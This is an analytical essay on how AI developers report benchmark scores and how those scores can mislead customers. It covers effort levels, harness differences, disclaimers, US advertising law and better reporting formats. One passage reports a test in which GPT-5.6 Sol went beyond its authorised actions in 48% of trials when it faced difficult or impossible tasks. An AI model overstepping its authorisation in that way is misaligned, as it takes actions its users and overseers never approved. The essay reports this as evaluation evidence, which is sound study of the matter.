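Developers have adapted the computation used in safety tests in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in weapons-related tests.

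### Safety scores in the hands of customers

A score that is suitable for deciding whether a model needs safeguards can badly mislead customers about how well it will do their work. Sol passed 10 of the 12 simulated attacks that OpenAI scored for it, a combined pass rate of 83.3%. A pass requires only one success in 16 trials, so the share of successful trials could be anywhere from 5% to 83%. A security company therefore can't infer from the pass rate that the model succeeds in about five attempts out of six. The score is useful for safety decisions because one success may be enough for someone misusing the model, but a customer needs to know how often an attempt works and the consequences of failure.

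Luna's biology score of 82.97% includes questions that the model refused or only partly answered, so a biologist who asked the same questions would get useful answers to a smaller share of them.

Elicitation can also give a model help that many customers can't provide. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, with and without being told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. Even without feedback, a question counted as solved if any submitted answer was right. The feedback can be realistic in a cyber test, because an attacker often finds out whether an attempt worked, but many customers have no such check.

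Safety tests may also omit results that a customer would want. In August, OpenAI skipped one of its three tests for the most dangerous biological capabilities because the model had already scored below the warning level on the other two, and a majority was enough to decide. This was a reasonable way to save effort, but it left the August models without a score on that task.

OpenAI sometimes warns readers about the difference. Next to Astra's exploit-writing results, OpenAI says that they reflect a special form of access and "not the default production configuration".

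OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reported a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond what they are authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. This is good evidence that the newer model behaves better on its own. Switching from Sol to Astra in production could bring a smaller improvement, because Sol's safeguards may already prevent many of these actions, as Auto-review did with unintended harm. Astra could also still overstep despite its 0% result. If OpenAI had run 100 trials, a model that oversteps 3% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of a perfect result.

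## What disclaimers and footnotes tell readers

In a two-sentence disclaimer below the last results table in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." It adds that it ran the GPT models in its research environment or through its API, "which may provide slightly different output from production ChatGPT" because of differences in system prompts, available tools, "etc."

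### The disclaimer clause by clause

The sentence about effort is a useful warning, but OpenAI doesn't say which setting produced each score or give the number of runs. It also doesn't report scores at the default setting, which most customers never change. A developer who wanted to reproduce one of Astra's scores would have to try the effort levels one by one.

"Any effort" can include levels that customers cannot buy, as it briefly did for one of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores during the launch-day revisions. The number of effort levels behind a score also varies by model. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is the best of six levels, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% comes from a single level.

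"Maximum" is ambiguous in the five rows where a lower score is better, because it could mean the highest score or the best one. In one of these rows, OpenAI gives Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%. OpenAI probably means that this is Astra's lowest rate at any effort level, although the literal meaning is the highest. If it is the lowest, customers who use other effort levels could see more hallucinations.

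The sentence about the test environment has a similar gap, because OpenAI wrote "or" and didn't mark which rows came from the API and which came from its research environment. Developers can check an API score themselves, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun a test in its research environment, so readers don't know which scores they could check.

OpenAI names only system prompts and tools as reasons ChatGPT's output may differ from the test results, and covers the other reasons with "etc." These include safeguards, lower effort and, for many people, a different model. OpenAI also doesn't say whether ChatGPT is likely to do better or worse than the model did in the test.

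OpenAI may be comparing the same model at the same effort in two environments. The sentence is more reasonable on that reading, because the difference could well be small. But that comparison is irrelevant to anyone whose plan provides a different model.

### How large "slightly" can be

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, so 3 points is a fair limit for a slight difference. This table compares that limit with differences that OpenAI and outside researchers have measured:

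| What changes | Test | Published or best score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat version of GPT-5.6 Sol replaces the API version | HealthBench Professional | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| The free plan's August default replaces Astra | HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 44.1% |
| Sol runs with effort unset instead of high | QuoteBench | 98.2% | 91.1% |
| Astra loses retained reasoning and compaction | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% |
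| Astra gains Auto-review | Unintended harm (lower is better) | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Only the last difference is slight, and it favours the product. The QuoteBench difference is four tasks out of 56, so chance could explain it. None of the rows isolates the effect of system prompts and tools, the two causes OpenAI names. "Slightly" could therefore be accurate for those two causes but still poorly describe what many customers experience.

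In its footnote about Sol, OpenAI likewise calls the chat version "slightly different", but the first row shows a 6.5-point gap. Lower effort probably explains part of that gap.

Even 3 points would matter in a close comparison. Astra leads the best rival by less than 3 points on six benchmarks in OpenAI's table: OSWorld 2.0, BrowseComp, Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, GPQA Diamond and HealthBench Professional. If Astra scored 3 points lower in production and its rivals matched their published scores, it would lose all six leads. Rivals' products probably score somewhat lower too, so the order might stay the same, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

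### What the footnotes add

OpenAI's numbered footnotes are more specific than the general disclaimer, but their quality varies a lot. For FrontierCode, OpenAI prints the full instruction it added to Astra's prompt and says it did not optimise the wording for the test. Another developer could repeat the run with the same instruction, but the footnote does not include Astra's score without it.

The ARC-AGI-3 footnote is much less helpful. OpenAI writes that its harness "changes two settings to better match real-world performance" and that the changes don't specifically target the benchmark. It doesn't name the settings or warn that the scores for Sol and Opus 5 in the same row come from a different harness. A reader quoted a 30% estimate for Sol from OpenAI's post on launch day. That estimate would have prevented most of the later confusion, but the footnote in a later copy of the post doesn't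 include it.

Two other footnotes concern changes Anthropic made to benchmarks when it tested its own models. OpenAI rejected Anthropic's modified tasks and grading for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and used scores from the official settings. For BenchCAD, OpenAI kept Claude scores that reflect three modifications and referred readers to Anthropic's system card for details. OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra's 95.9% on BenchCAD came from the modified test, so part of its 11.6-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 might come from a difference between the tests rather than between the models.

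The clearest disclosures are in the tables themselves. OpenAI labels one row "no tools" and another "w/ tools", and it reports results for unintended harm in separate rows with and without Auto-review. Readers can compare those rows to see how much the safeguard changes the results, but no footnote in the announcement lets them do the same for effort level.

### From o1 to GPT-6.2

The warning about production predates the rule about effort. In the system card for o1, its first full reasoning model, OpenAI (2024) wrote that exact numbers for the production model "may vary slightly" depending on system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. By listing "final parameters", OpenAI acknowledged that the released model might differ from the tested one. The warning was sensible, since a few months later the released o3 scored more than 20 points below its preview on ARC-AGI-1.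 OpenAI doesn't mention parameters in Astra's disclaimer.

OpenAI was more precise about effort in its December 2025 announcement of GPT-5.2, so customers knew which setting to choose. It said it ran the models at the highest effort available in the API (xhigh for GPT-5.2 and high for GPT-5.1), except in professional tests, which used the top level in ChatGPT Pro. It also warned that output from a research environment might differ slightly from production ChatGPT in some cases.

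With Astra, OpenAI stopped naming the effort level in its note and instead described scores as "the maximum at any effort". The new rule avoids understating a model that does best below the top setting, but readers lost the most useful detail in the old note, the effort level. OpenAI could have adopted the new rule and still printed the level beside each score.

The choice of effort level sometimes makes little difference to a score. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 78.3% on Agents' Last Exam at xhigh effort and 77.6% at max, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. OpenAI quoted the higher figure, which put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2.

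OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's score on Agents' Last Exam excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had helped. This exclusion is unlikely to explain Astra's lead. Even if Fable had passed all nine tasks, it would have caught up with Astra only if the benchmark had fewer than 45 tasks. The benchmark is probably larger than that, because each task in such a small set would be worth more than two points, and Astra's two scores are less than a point apart.

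OpenAI's choice of rival mattered more. 极客公园 points out that OpenAI's text didn't mention Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although OpenAI's own chart showed it scoring 77.4% at high effort for almost the same cost per task as Astra. Astra led Gemini by 0.9 points.

Scores from different announcements may also not be comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, which implies a score of about 73% for the older model. In September, OpenAI had reported 59.3% for that model on a benchmark of the same name. Something in the test must have changed, such as the tasks, the grading or the harness. Anyone who subtracted the September score from the November one would conclude that the model had improved by 19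 points in eleven weeks.

OpenAI offered the new models through ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. 极客公园 reported that neither model was available in ordinary ChatGPT chats at launch. People who used only those chats therefore could not use the models that earned the scores, at any effort level.

### Notes from Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic gives safeguards more prominence than OpenAI does. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains near the top how Fable's safeguards set it apart from Mythos. It also labels some scores with their effort level, such as xhigh for Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0. A customer can see from the label which setting to use, but not how many points the model would lose at a lower one.

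Anthropic's notes can also omit a number that readers need. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Anthropic reported 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 17.1% for Fable 5. According to the software company Vellum, Fable 5 scored zero wherever its safeguards intervened. Without knowing how often that happened, readers can't tell whether Fable 5.1 was better or just blocked less often.

The note doesn't include the number of tasks the safeguards stopped. If Fable 5.1 was never blocked and the two models were equally good on the remaining tasks, the safeguards would have had to stop about 46% of Fable 5's tasks to produce the whole gap. That is a high rate for ordinary business work, given that Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, so most of the improvement is probably real.

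Anthropic also handles corrections better than OpenAI. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 opens with a dated changelog, in which Anthropic reports that it had labelled figures in three sections "Mythos" when they showed Fable. When OpenAI revised Astra's launch scores, a journalist had to compare archived copies of the page to find out what had changed.

Google's 2025 notes on Gemini 2.5 Pro included several details that OpenAI's disclaimer leaves out. Google said the scores came from single attempts through its public API, with a named model version and default sampling settings. For smaller benchmarks, it averaged several trials. A developer with only an API account could follow that description.

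Meta has sometimes named the effort setting too. Vellum reports that Meta gave its model Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 75.4% on DeepSWE at maximum reasoning, compared with 74.1% for Astra in OpenAI's table. Meta's score is the one at maximum effort, while OpenAI's is the best at any effort. But noise matters more here than this difference in rules, because the benchmark has only 113 tasks and a single run therefore has a standard error of about 4 points.

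Outside testers often state the test conditions alongside the result. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made no progress over GPT-6 Astra on its coding index, and says in the same sentence that it used the Codex harness at max effort. It also reports a 59% hallucination rate for the model "at max effort" on its own knowledge test. Someone who quotes either sentence will probably include the condition.

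### How caveats disappear

A caveat can get lost even when the tester publishes everything. ARC Prize listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores for two harnesses and every effort level. OpenAI's results table contained one of those scores, with the vague footnote about two settings. The opening paragraphs of the announcement, where OpenAI first mentions the 99.9%, have no footnote mark.

The day after the launch, TNW (2026) reported that Astra had scored 99.9% on a benchmark "where its predecessor scored just 7.8%". Both numbers were correct, but they came from different harnesses. In a later article on the two harnesses, TNW admitted that it had left out the caveat and had described human parity on the same basis in a follow-up.

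TNW's reporter would have had to open the footnote, notice that it applied only to Astra, and look up ARC Prize's own results. This was possible, though it takes time on launch day. According to TNW, The New Stack published the two harness scores side by side a day later. For GPT-6.2, Newsroom America kept OpenAI's note about the nine excluded tasks, which was simple enough to fit in one sentence.

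The same symbol can also mean different things in different versions of a benchmark table. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains in a caption to Anthropic's table that an asterisk marks a score on which Fable 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 because of fallbacks. In R&D World's version of the table, an asterisk means that the two models effectively matched, so a reader of both articles could easily apply the wrong explanation.

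Corrections to an announcement are also slow to reach the articles that cite it. Vellum's article on Astra gives Fable 5 a score of 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, citing OpenAI's announcement, but a later copy of the announcement gives 44.5%.

### When missing settings make models look weaker

Academic papers often omit test settings too, which can hide an unusually weak test. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large research index for language-model papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. From 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 that tested a named model on a task in medicine, law, coding, education, science or a residual category. They used a DeepSeek model to extract details from each paper and checked its output against a sample they had coded themselves.

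Checking whether papers disclosed the reasoning mode required the full text, which was available for 4,766 papers. Of these, 524 tested a model capable of reasoning, and 111 of the 524 (21.2%, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.5 points) disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Only 2.2% of abstracts did.

The figure is an estimate for papers with accessible text, and the DeepSeek model may have missed some disclosures, though it would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a smaller audit by other researchers that found the same pattern in 159 medical papers from leading journals. Of those, 96.9% named the model version, but only 6.3% reported whether the model had web access.

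Suppose a researcher tests a small model with reasoning off, no tools and a single short prompt, and it diagnoses patients badly. If the abstract says that "AI" fails at diagnosis, a doctor may conclude that a current reasoning model would fail too. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested. Of 3,868 papers from 2026, 185 focused on no model newer than GPT-3.5.

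Several small handicaps can add up to a large one. If each of nine settings cut a model's performance by 5% and the effects were independent, the model would keep only 63% of its performance (0.95⁹). Gringras and Salahshoor warn that settings interact in practice, so this figure is only an illustration.

Gringras and Salahshoor also used Epoch AI's combined capability index to compare each paper's best model with the strongest one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But the size of the gap is quite uncertain. Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

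Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many of the reported failures a stronger configuration would have avoided. Still, a reader who combines company announcements with research papers can be misled by both. Announcements tend to show what a model does under good conditions, while papers may show an older model under poor ones, and both often leave out the settings.

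### What US advertising law requires

A company that publishes benchmark scores to sell a model is making an advertising claim. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who interpret it reasonably and concerns something that affects their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

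When a company addresses specialists, the FTC considers what a reasonable specialist would understand. OpenAI wrote a single announcement for developers choosing an API model, who may know that effort affects scores, and for people deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT, who may not.

The FTC also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, whether the advertisement states the claim or only implies it. OpenAI can easily substantiate the claim that Astra scored 99.9% in a test. If customers reasonably took the score to mean that the product they were buying would perform that well, OpenAI would need evidence for that too.

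A footnote can qualify a claim but cannot correct a false one. In its guidance for online advertising, the FTC asks companies to put a disclosure close to the claim, make it easy to notice and write it in language the audience understands. A disclosure that contradicts the claim is not enough. The FTC also warned in its 1983 statement that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because a reasonable reader may look only at the headline.

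By that standard, the disclaimer under Astra's tables is weak. It is far from the opening paragraphs, it describes the difference as slight, and it doesn't mention that free users get another model. OpenAI's best defence would be that a benchmark score is a test result, not a promise about anybody's results. It could add that the announcement lists the plans that include Astra. Both arguments are serious, and a case would probably depend on evidence of how customers understood the scores.

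A benchmark score described as "the maximum at any effort" is similar to an "up to" claim in advertising. In 2012, five companies that sold replacement windows settled FTC charges over advertised energy savings, some of which were stated as "up to 47%". The settlements barred them from advertising a maximum saving unless they could show that all or almost all customers were likely to achieve it. A study for the FTC then found that many people who read such an advertisement expected to get the maximum. The settlements bind only those companies, but they show that the words "up to" may not be enough to keep a best-case number from being deceptive.

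The closest AI case concerns Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, barely better than a coin toss. The FTC also alleged that Workado had claimed the underlying model was trained on a wide range of material, when it was built to classify academic writing.

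The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The order bars the company from advertising the accuracy of such products without reliable evidence, and it required the company to notify eligible customers about the settlement. The case resembles the problem with headline scores, because a number can be accurate for one kind of use and badly wrong for the use customers have in mind. But a case against OpenAI would be much harder to bring. The FTC alleged that Workado lacked evidence for its accuracy claim, whereas OpenAI has real test results and publishes a disclaimer.

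No regulator appears to have brought a case over the effort level, harness or choice of runs behind a language model's benchmark score. California's attorney general sued OpenAI the day before it released GPT-6.2, but that case concerns safety incidents during testing, according to 极客公园. A rival company could also sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law. Rivals have more reason than most customers to check the figures, because developers print competitors' scores next to their own.

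## Ways to report the gap

Reporting GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 more fully could have cost anywhere from nothing to more than $250,000. The run behind that score cost $18,817 at retail prices. This table shows what other reports would have cost, based on totals of the costs published in ARC Prize's results. It leaves out the effort level "none", which customers can't choose because OpenAI's API rejects it for Astra.

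| What the tester reports | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score only | 1 | $18,817 |
| Headline score and a medium-effort score | 2 | $38,102 |
| Headline score and the Standard-harness score at the same effort | 2 | $59,522 |
| All five effort levels on sale, in one harness | 5 | $94,879 |
| All five levels in both harnesses | 10 | $285,255 |

### Two scores, a curve or a frontier

The easiest useful addition is the score at the default setting, reported beside the maximum. Most customers could see from it roughly what performance they will get, though not how the model performs at the settings in between. Reports also need to name the product, because an API, a coding agent and a chat app can have different defaults. For Astra, even the API default is unclear. OpenAI lists five supported levels on its model page but doesn't say which one applies if a developer leaves the setting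 blank.

A curve covers the settings in between, and its usefulness depends on what the tester puts on the horizontal axis. Effort levels help a customer choose a setting, but they are a poor basis for comparing models because one model's "medium" can be equivalent to another's "low". Token counts are easier to compare but don't reflect price. According to Artificial Analysis, a million output tokens cost $40 from GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 from GPT-6.2 Sol. Cost is the best axis for a buyer, although the curve goes out of date when a developer changes its prices.

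ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost and joins each model's effort levels with a line. Each point needs an effort label because cost doesn't always rise with effort. For Astra in the Provider Adapter, every increase in effort made the run cheaper, so the rightmost point would be the lowest effort level, where readers might expect the maximum. According to its notes, the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. If ARC Prize applied that rule strictly, none of Astra's runs would appear.

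Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, recommend a curve that they call an anytime profile. The tester chooses K budgets, b₁ to b_K, in tokens or steps, and measures the accuracy Acc(b) at each one. The average summarises the curve:

AUC = (1/K) × Σ Acc(b_k)

If we treat Astra's five effort levels as budgets, the average is 98.7% in the Provider Adapter and 46.6% in the Standard harness. This applies the formula loosely, because an effort level doesn't fix the number of tokens.

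The average doesn't show how a model's score changes with the budget. A model that scores 40%, 60% and 80% at three budgets has the same average as one that scores 60% at all three. But a customer with little money should choose the second, and a customer with plenty should choose the first. The average also depends on which budgets the tester chooses. If the tester adds a larger budget at which the first model scores 85% and the second still scores 60%, the first model's average becomes more than 6 points higher than the second's.

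Nwadike and colleagues suggest stopping the model when it reaches each budget. This can understate how well the model would perform for a customer at a cheaper setting. OpenAI warns that a model may hit its token limit before it writes any visible answer, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. At low effort, the model might have given a short, correct answer for the same money. Testers can avoid this problem by using the effort levels on sale, but they then have less control over the budget.

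A cost frontier combines the curves of many models and highlights only the best score at each price. Which models are on the frontier also depends on the choice of axis. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis's frontier for cost per task included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, while its frontier for output tokens included only OpenAI models and Claude Fable 5.2. Meta therefore probably reached the cost frontier through low prices rather than short answers.

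Frontiers are good for making a shortlist, but they hide near misses, such as a model half a point below the line that may be just as good. Picking the best result at each price also brings back some selection bias. Frontiers are the most expensive format to produce because someone has to test every competing model at several settings.

### Labels and logs

Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, staff report Standard and Provider Adapter results separately and name the harness each time. If they leave out an effort level, they have to say so and explain why. Adding these labels requires no further testing once both runs exist.

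The same harness label can still refer to different software. "Provider Adapter", for example, refers to one set of memory features with GPT models and may refer to another with Claude. Readers need more than the label to know which features a particular model had. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and configurations, along with replays of the games.

ARC Prize also lets developers display a badge beside scores it has verified. When it announced the badge, ARC Prize argued that self-reported scores differ too much in their data and prompts for fair comparison. The badge shows who checked the score, but developers may change only its size, so it would look the same beside Astra's 99.9% as beside its 62.7%. ARC Prize accepts money from AI companies, but its policy gives sponsors no influence over testing or publication. An academic panel reviews the methods but doesn't check every result.

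For scores that change after publication, the best format is a dated log. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the new ExploitBench would have needed two lines:

- 3 September 2026: changed from 5.5% to 11.5%. The new run hit fewer limits and used a reasoning level that customers can't buy.
- After 4 September 2026, exact date unknown: changed back to 5.5%, probably because of that reasoning level.

If the page had included these lines, Forlini would not have needed archived copies to reconstruct the changes. A company could still recheck only its disappointing results, but a log kept over several launches would show whether the revisions usually favoured the company.

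A log should also record changes to the benchmark. In its September results table, OpenAI reported a score of 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. By November the index had reached version 5, and the same model scored about 57. Without the version numbers, a reader could conclude that Astra had got worse.

### Standards for evaluators

Official guidance on reporting is still new. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft and acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft practices as voluntary. They cover choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

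According to NIST's *New Report*, common statistical analyses of benchmarks may conflate different notions of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. Treating a maximum-effort score as a forecast of what users will get at default settings similarly conflates two notions of performance, and a more precise margin of error would not correct the mistake.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, published best practices for automated evaluations in July. The document does not cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards or how to interpret results. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but it refers evaluators elsewhere for advice on harness design, which made the largest difference to Astra's score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, is meant to apply more widely and gives principles for developers,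 outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers.

Nwadike and colleagues recommend that a paper reporting only final answers should at least state the prompt format, temperature, number of attempts, token limit and access to tools. This would make many scores easier to compare, but the list omits safeguards, cost and the date of the test. The temperature item no longer applies to Astra, because OpenAI tells developers to remove that setting from any request that uses reasoning, and Astra can't run with reasoning switched off. A checklist for current models should include the effort level instead.

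### The ARC-AGI-3 entry rewritten

In OpenAI's results table, the entry is "ARC-AGI-3: 99.9%", with a footnote about two unnamed settings. A complete entry could look like this:

| Field | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Score | 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games |
| Model version | gpt-6-astra; exact checkpoint unknown |
| Harness | Provider Adapter, with retained reasoning and compaction; no added tools |
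| Reasoning effort | High, the best of six levels tested |
| Attempts | One run, not averaged |
| Safeguards | Unknown |
| Cost | $18,817 at retail prices, or about $342 per game |
| Date | Published 3 September 2026; test date unknown |
| Tester | ARC Prize |
| Standard harness | 54.8% at high effort; 62.7% at maximum effort |
| Default setting | Default effort unknown; at medium, 98.4% in the adapter and 38.6% in the Standard harness |

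The "Tester" row involves an inference. OpenAI didn't credit ARC Prize in its results table, but it cited ARC Prize's matching score to Forlini.

The entry gives two Standard scores. It includes 54.8% because that run used high effort, as the 99.9% run did, so the difference between them comes from the harness, apart from chance. It includes 62.7% because that is Astra's best score in the Standard harness, but the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% reflects a change in effort as well as harness.

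Some unknown fields matter more than others. The missing information about safeguards probably makes little difference, because puzzle games are unlikely to trigger a filter for dangerous requests. The default effort hardly matters in the Provider Adapter either, because all five available effort levels scored at least 98%. In the Standard harness, however, the default score could be anywhere from 17.5% to 62.7%. The medium-effort scores in the table are a reasonable guess at the default scores, since OpenAI uses medium as the default for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

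The missing checkpoint is a problem for anyone who wants to repeat the test later. OpenAI's model page lists only one snapshot, "gpt-6-astra", which has no date. A tester who gets a different score next year could not tell from the name whether the model had changed.

A news report has room for only one sentence: "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with OpenAI's memory features switched on and at most 62.7% without them, according to the nonprofit ARC Prize."

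Buntz (2026) did something similar in a launch-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, by putting the lower score first, which protects readers who stop halfway. However, Buntz's term for the memory features, "custom adapter", is slightly misleading because it could suggest software written for this benchmark. TNW notes that any developer can use the same features through OpenAI's API.

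The sentence leaves out the effort level because effort made little difference in the adapter. On another benchmark, effort may be the most important condition to mention, as it was for Claude Opus 4.8 on QuoteBench. A reporter with space for one condition should choose the one that changes the score most.

### Matching the format to the reader

A company choosing a model for its software should start with a cost frontier, then test two or three configurations on its own work. Its cost per task won't exactly match the published figure, because its tasks may be longer or easier than the benchmark's. OpenAI similarly advises developers to use xhigh effort only when their own tests show a benefit that justifies the cost and delay.

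Dollar costs mean little to a ChatGPT subscriber, who pays a monthly fee for a limited allowance. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna. A label for casual users should name the model the app selects and give its score at the app's default setting. It could also show how much of the allowance a higher setting is likely to use.

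OpenAI's page has sensible advice for these users, but no scores. OpenAI explains that higher effort doesn't always improve an answer and can't supply a missing file, and that Astra at low effort can outperform Sol at high effort. A subscriber could use that advice more easily if OpenAI published the scores and typical allowance use for both options.

Researchers who compare models need the whole curve, both in a shared harness and in each developer's own. They also need the result on every task, so they can compare two models task by task and remove the effect of chance differences in how hard the tasks are.

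For a safety regulator, the most important result is the score at the largest budget, measured with safeguards off and reported with the elicitation methods. Scores at smaller budgets are useful too, because if the score is still rising at the largest budget, the tester probably hasn't found the model's limit. The regulator also needs a test with safeguards on to judge how well they work. A default-effort score would add little to an assessment of dangerous capabilities.

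### Cost, changing defaults and unread tables

The main objection to fuller reporting is the expense. ARC Prize's complete set of twelve runs cost $358,503, about 19 times as much as the run behind the headline score. Many university groups couldn't afford that, and even a large company might prefer to spend the money on new tests.

The best reply is that developers often have the extra scores already. A company that reports "the maximum at any effort" must have tested more than one effort level, so it could publish the other scores without new runs. It would still need new runs to report scores from a second harness, or from other effort levels on a benchmark that it ran only once.

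ARC-AGI-3 is also unusually expensive to run. By comparison, if Astra used 30,000 output tokens on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, one run would cost about $300 at $50 per million tokens, and running all five effort levels would cost about $1,500.

For more expensive benchmarks, a tester can run the headline setting on every task and the default on a random sample. Suppose the sample has 100 tasks, and the model solves 15 of them only at the headline setting and 5 only at the default. The estimated gap is 10 points, with a standard error of 4.4. A buyer would learn that the default is probably worse, but not whether the loss is closer to 5 points or 15. With 500 tasks and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 1.9 points.

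A second objection is that defaults can change within weeks, as Claude Code's did in spring 2026, so a printed default score might be wrong before most customers see it. But if the developer has published the score at every effort level, a change from high to medium needs no new test, because readers can look up the score once the developer announces the new default. A change to the system prompt or router does need a new test, so the default score should always have a date.

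Default scores can also be unfair to models that answer briefly unless asked to do more. GPT-5.4 mini's low default score in EngTrace is an example. If buyers ranked models by default scores alone, developers would have a reason to raise their defaults, and customers would pay for reasoning they often don't need. Testers can reduce this problem by printing the typical token count or cost beside each score. GPT-5.4 mini's scores would then appear as 85.2% with 632 tokens and 96.9% with 1,256, and a buyer could decide whether the improvement was worth doubling the output.

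Adding eleven fields to every benchmark would make an announcement much harder to use, and readers may skip long tables. The developer can keep its short results table if it prints the most important condition beside the score, for example "99.9% (high effort, Provider Adapter)", and links to a full entry that researchers can download. The link alone would not be enough, since few people will open it.

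Every tester can state the model name, effort level, harness, tools, safeguards, number of runs, test date and who ran the test. These facts should already be in the test records, so reporting them takes minutes. Keeping a revision log takes only a little more work. Developers should also publish scores from the effort levels they have already run, since this requires no more computing.

It is reasonable to ask large companies to include a default-setting score for each benchmark in their main table, and to use a sample of tasks where a full run is too expensive. A university group with one small grant should not have to do the same. Outside testers are better placed than developers to produce cost frontiers and shared-harness comparisons, because developers have an interest in which rivals and settings appear. If a developer can't reveal a detail for security reasons, it should write "withheld"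 in that field, because readers could take a blank to mean that the test used the same setting as the product.
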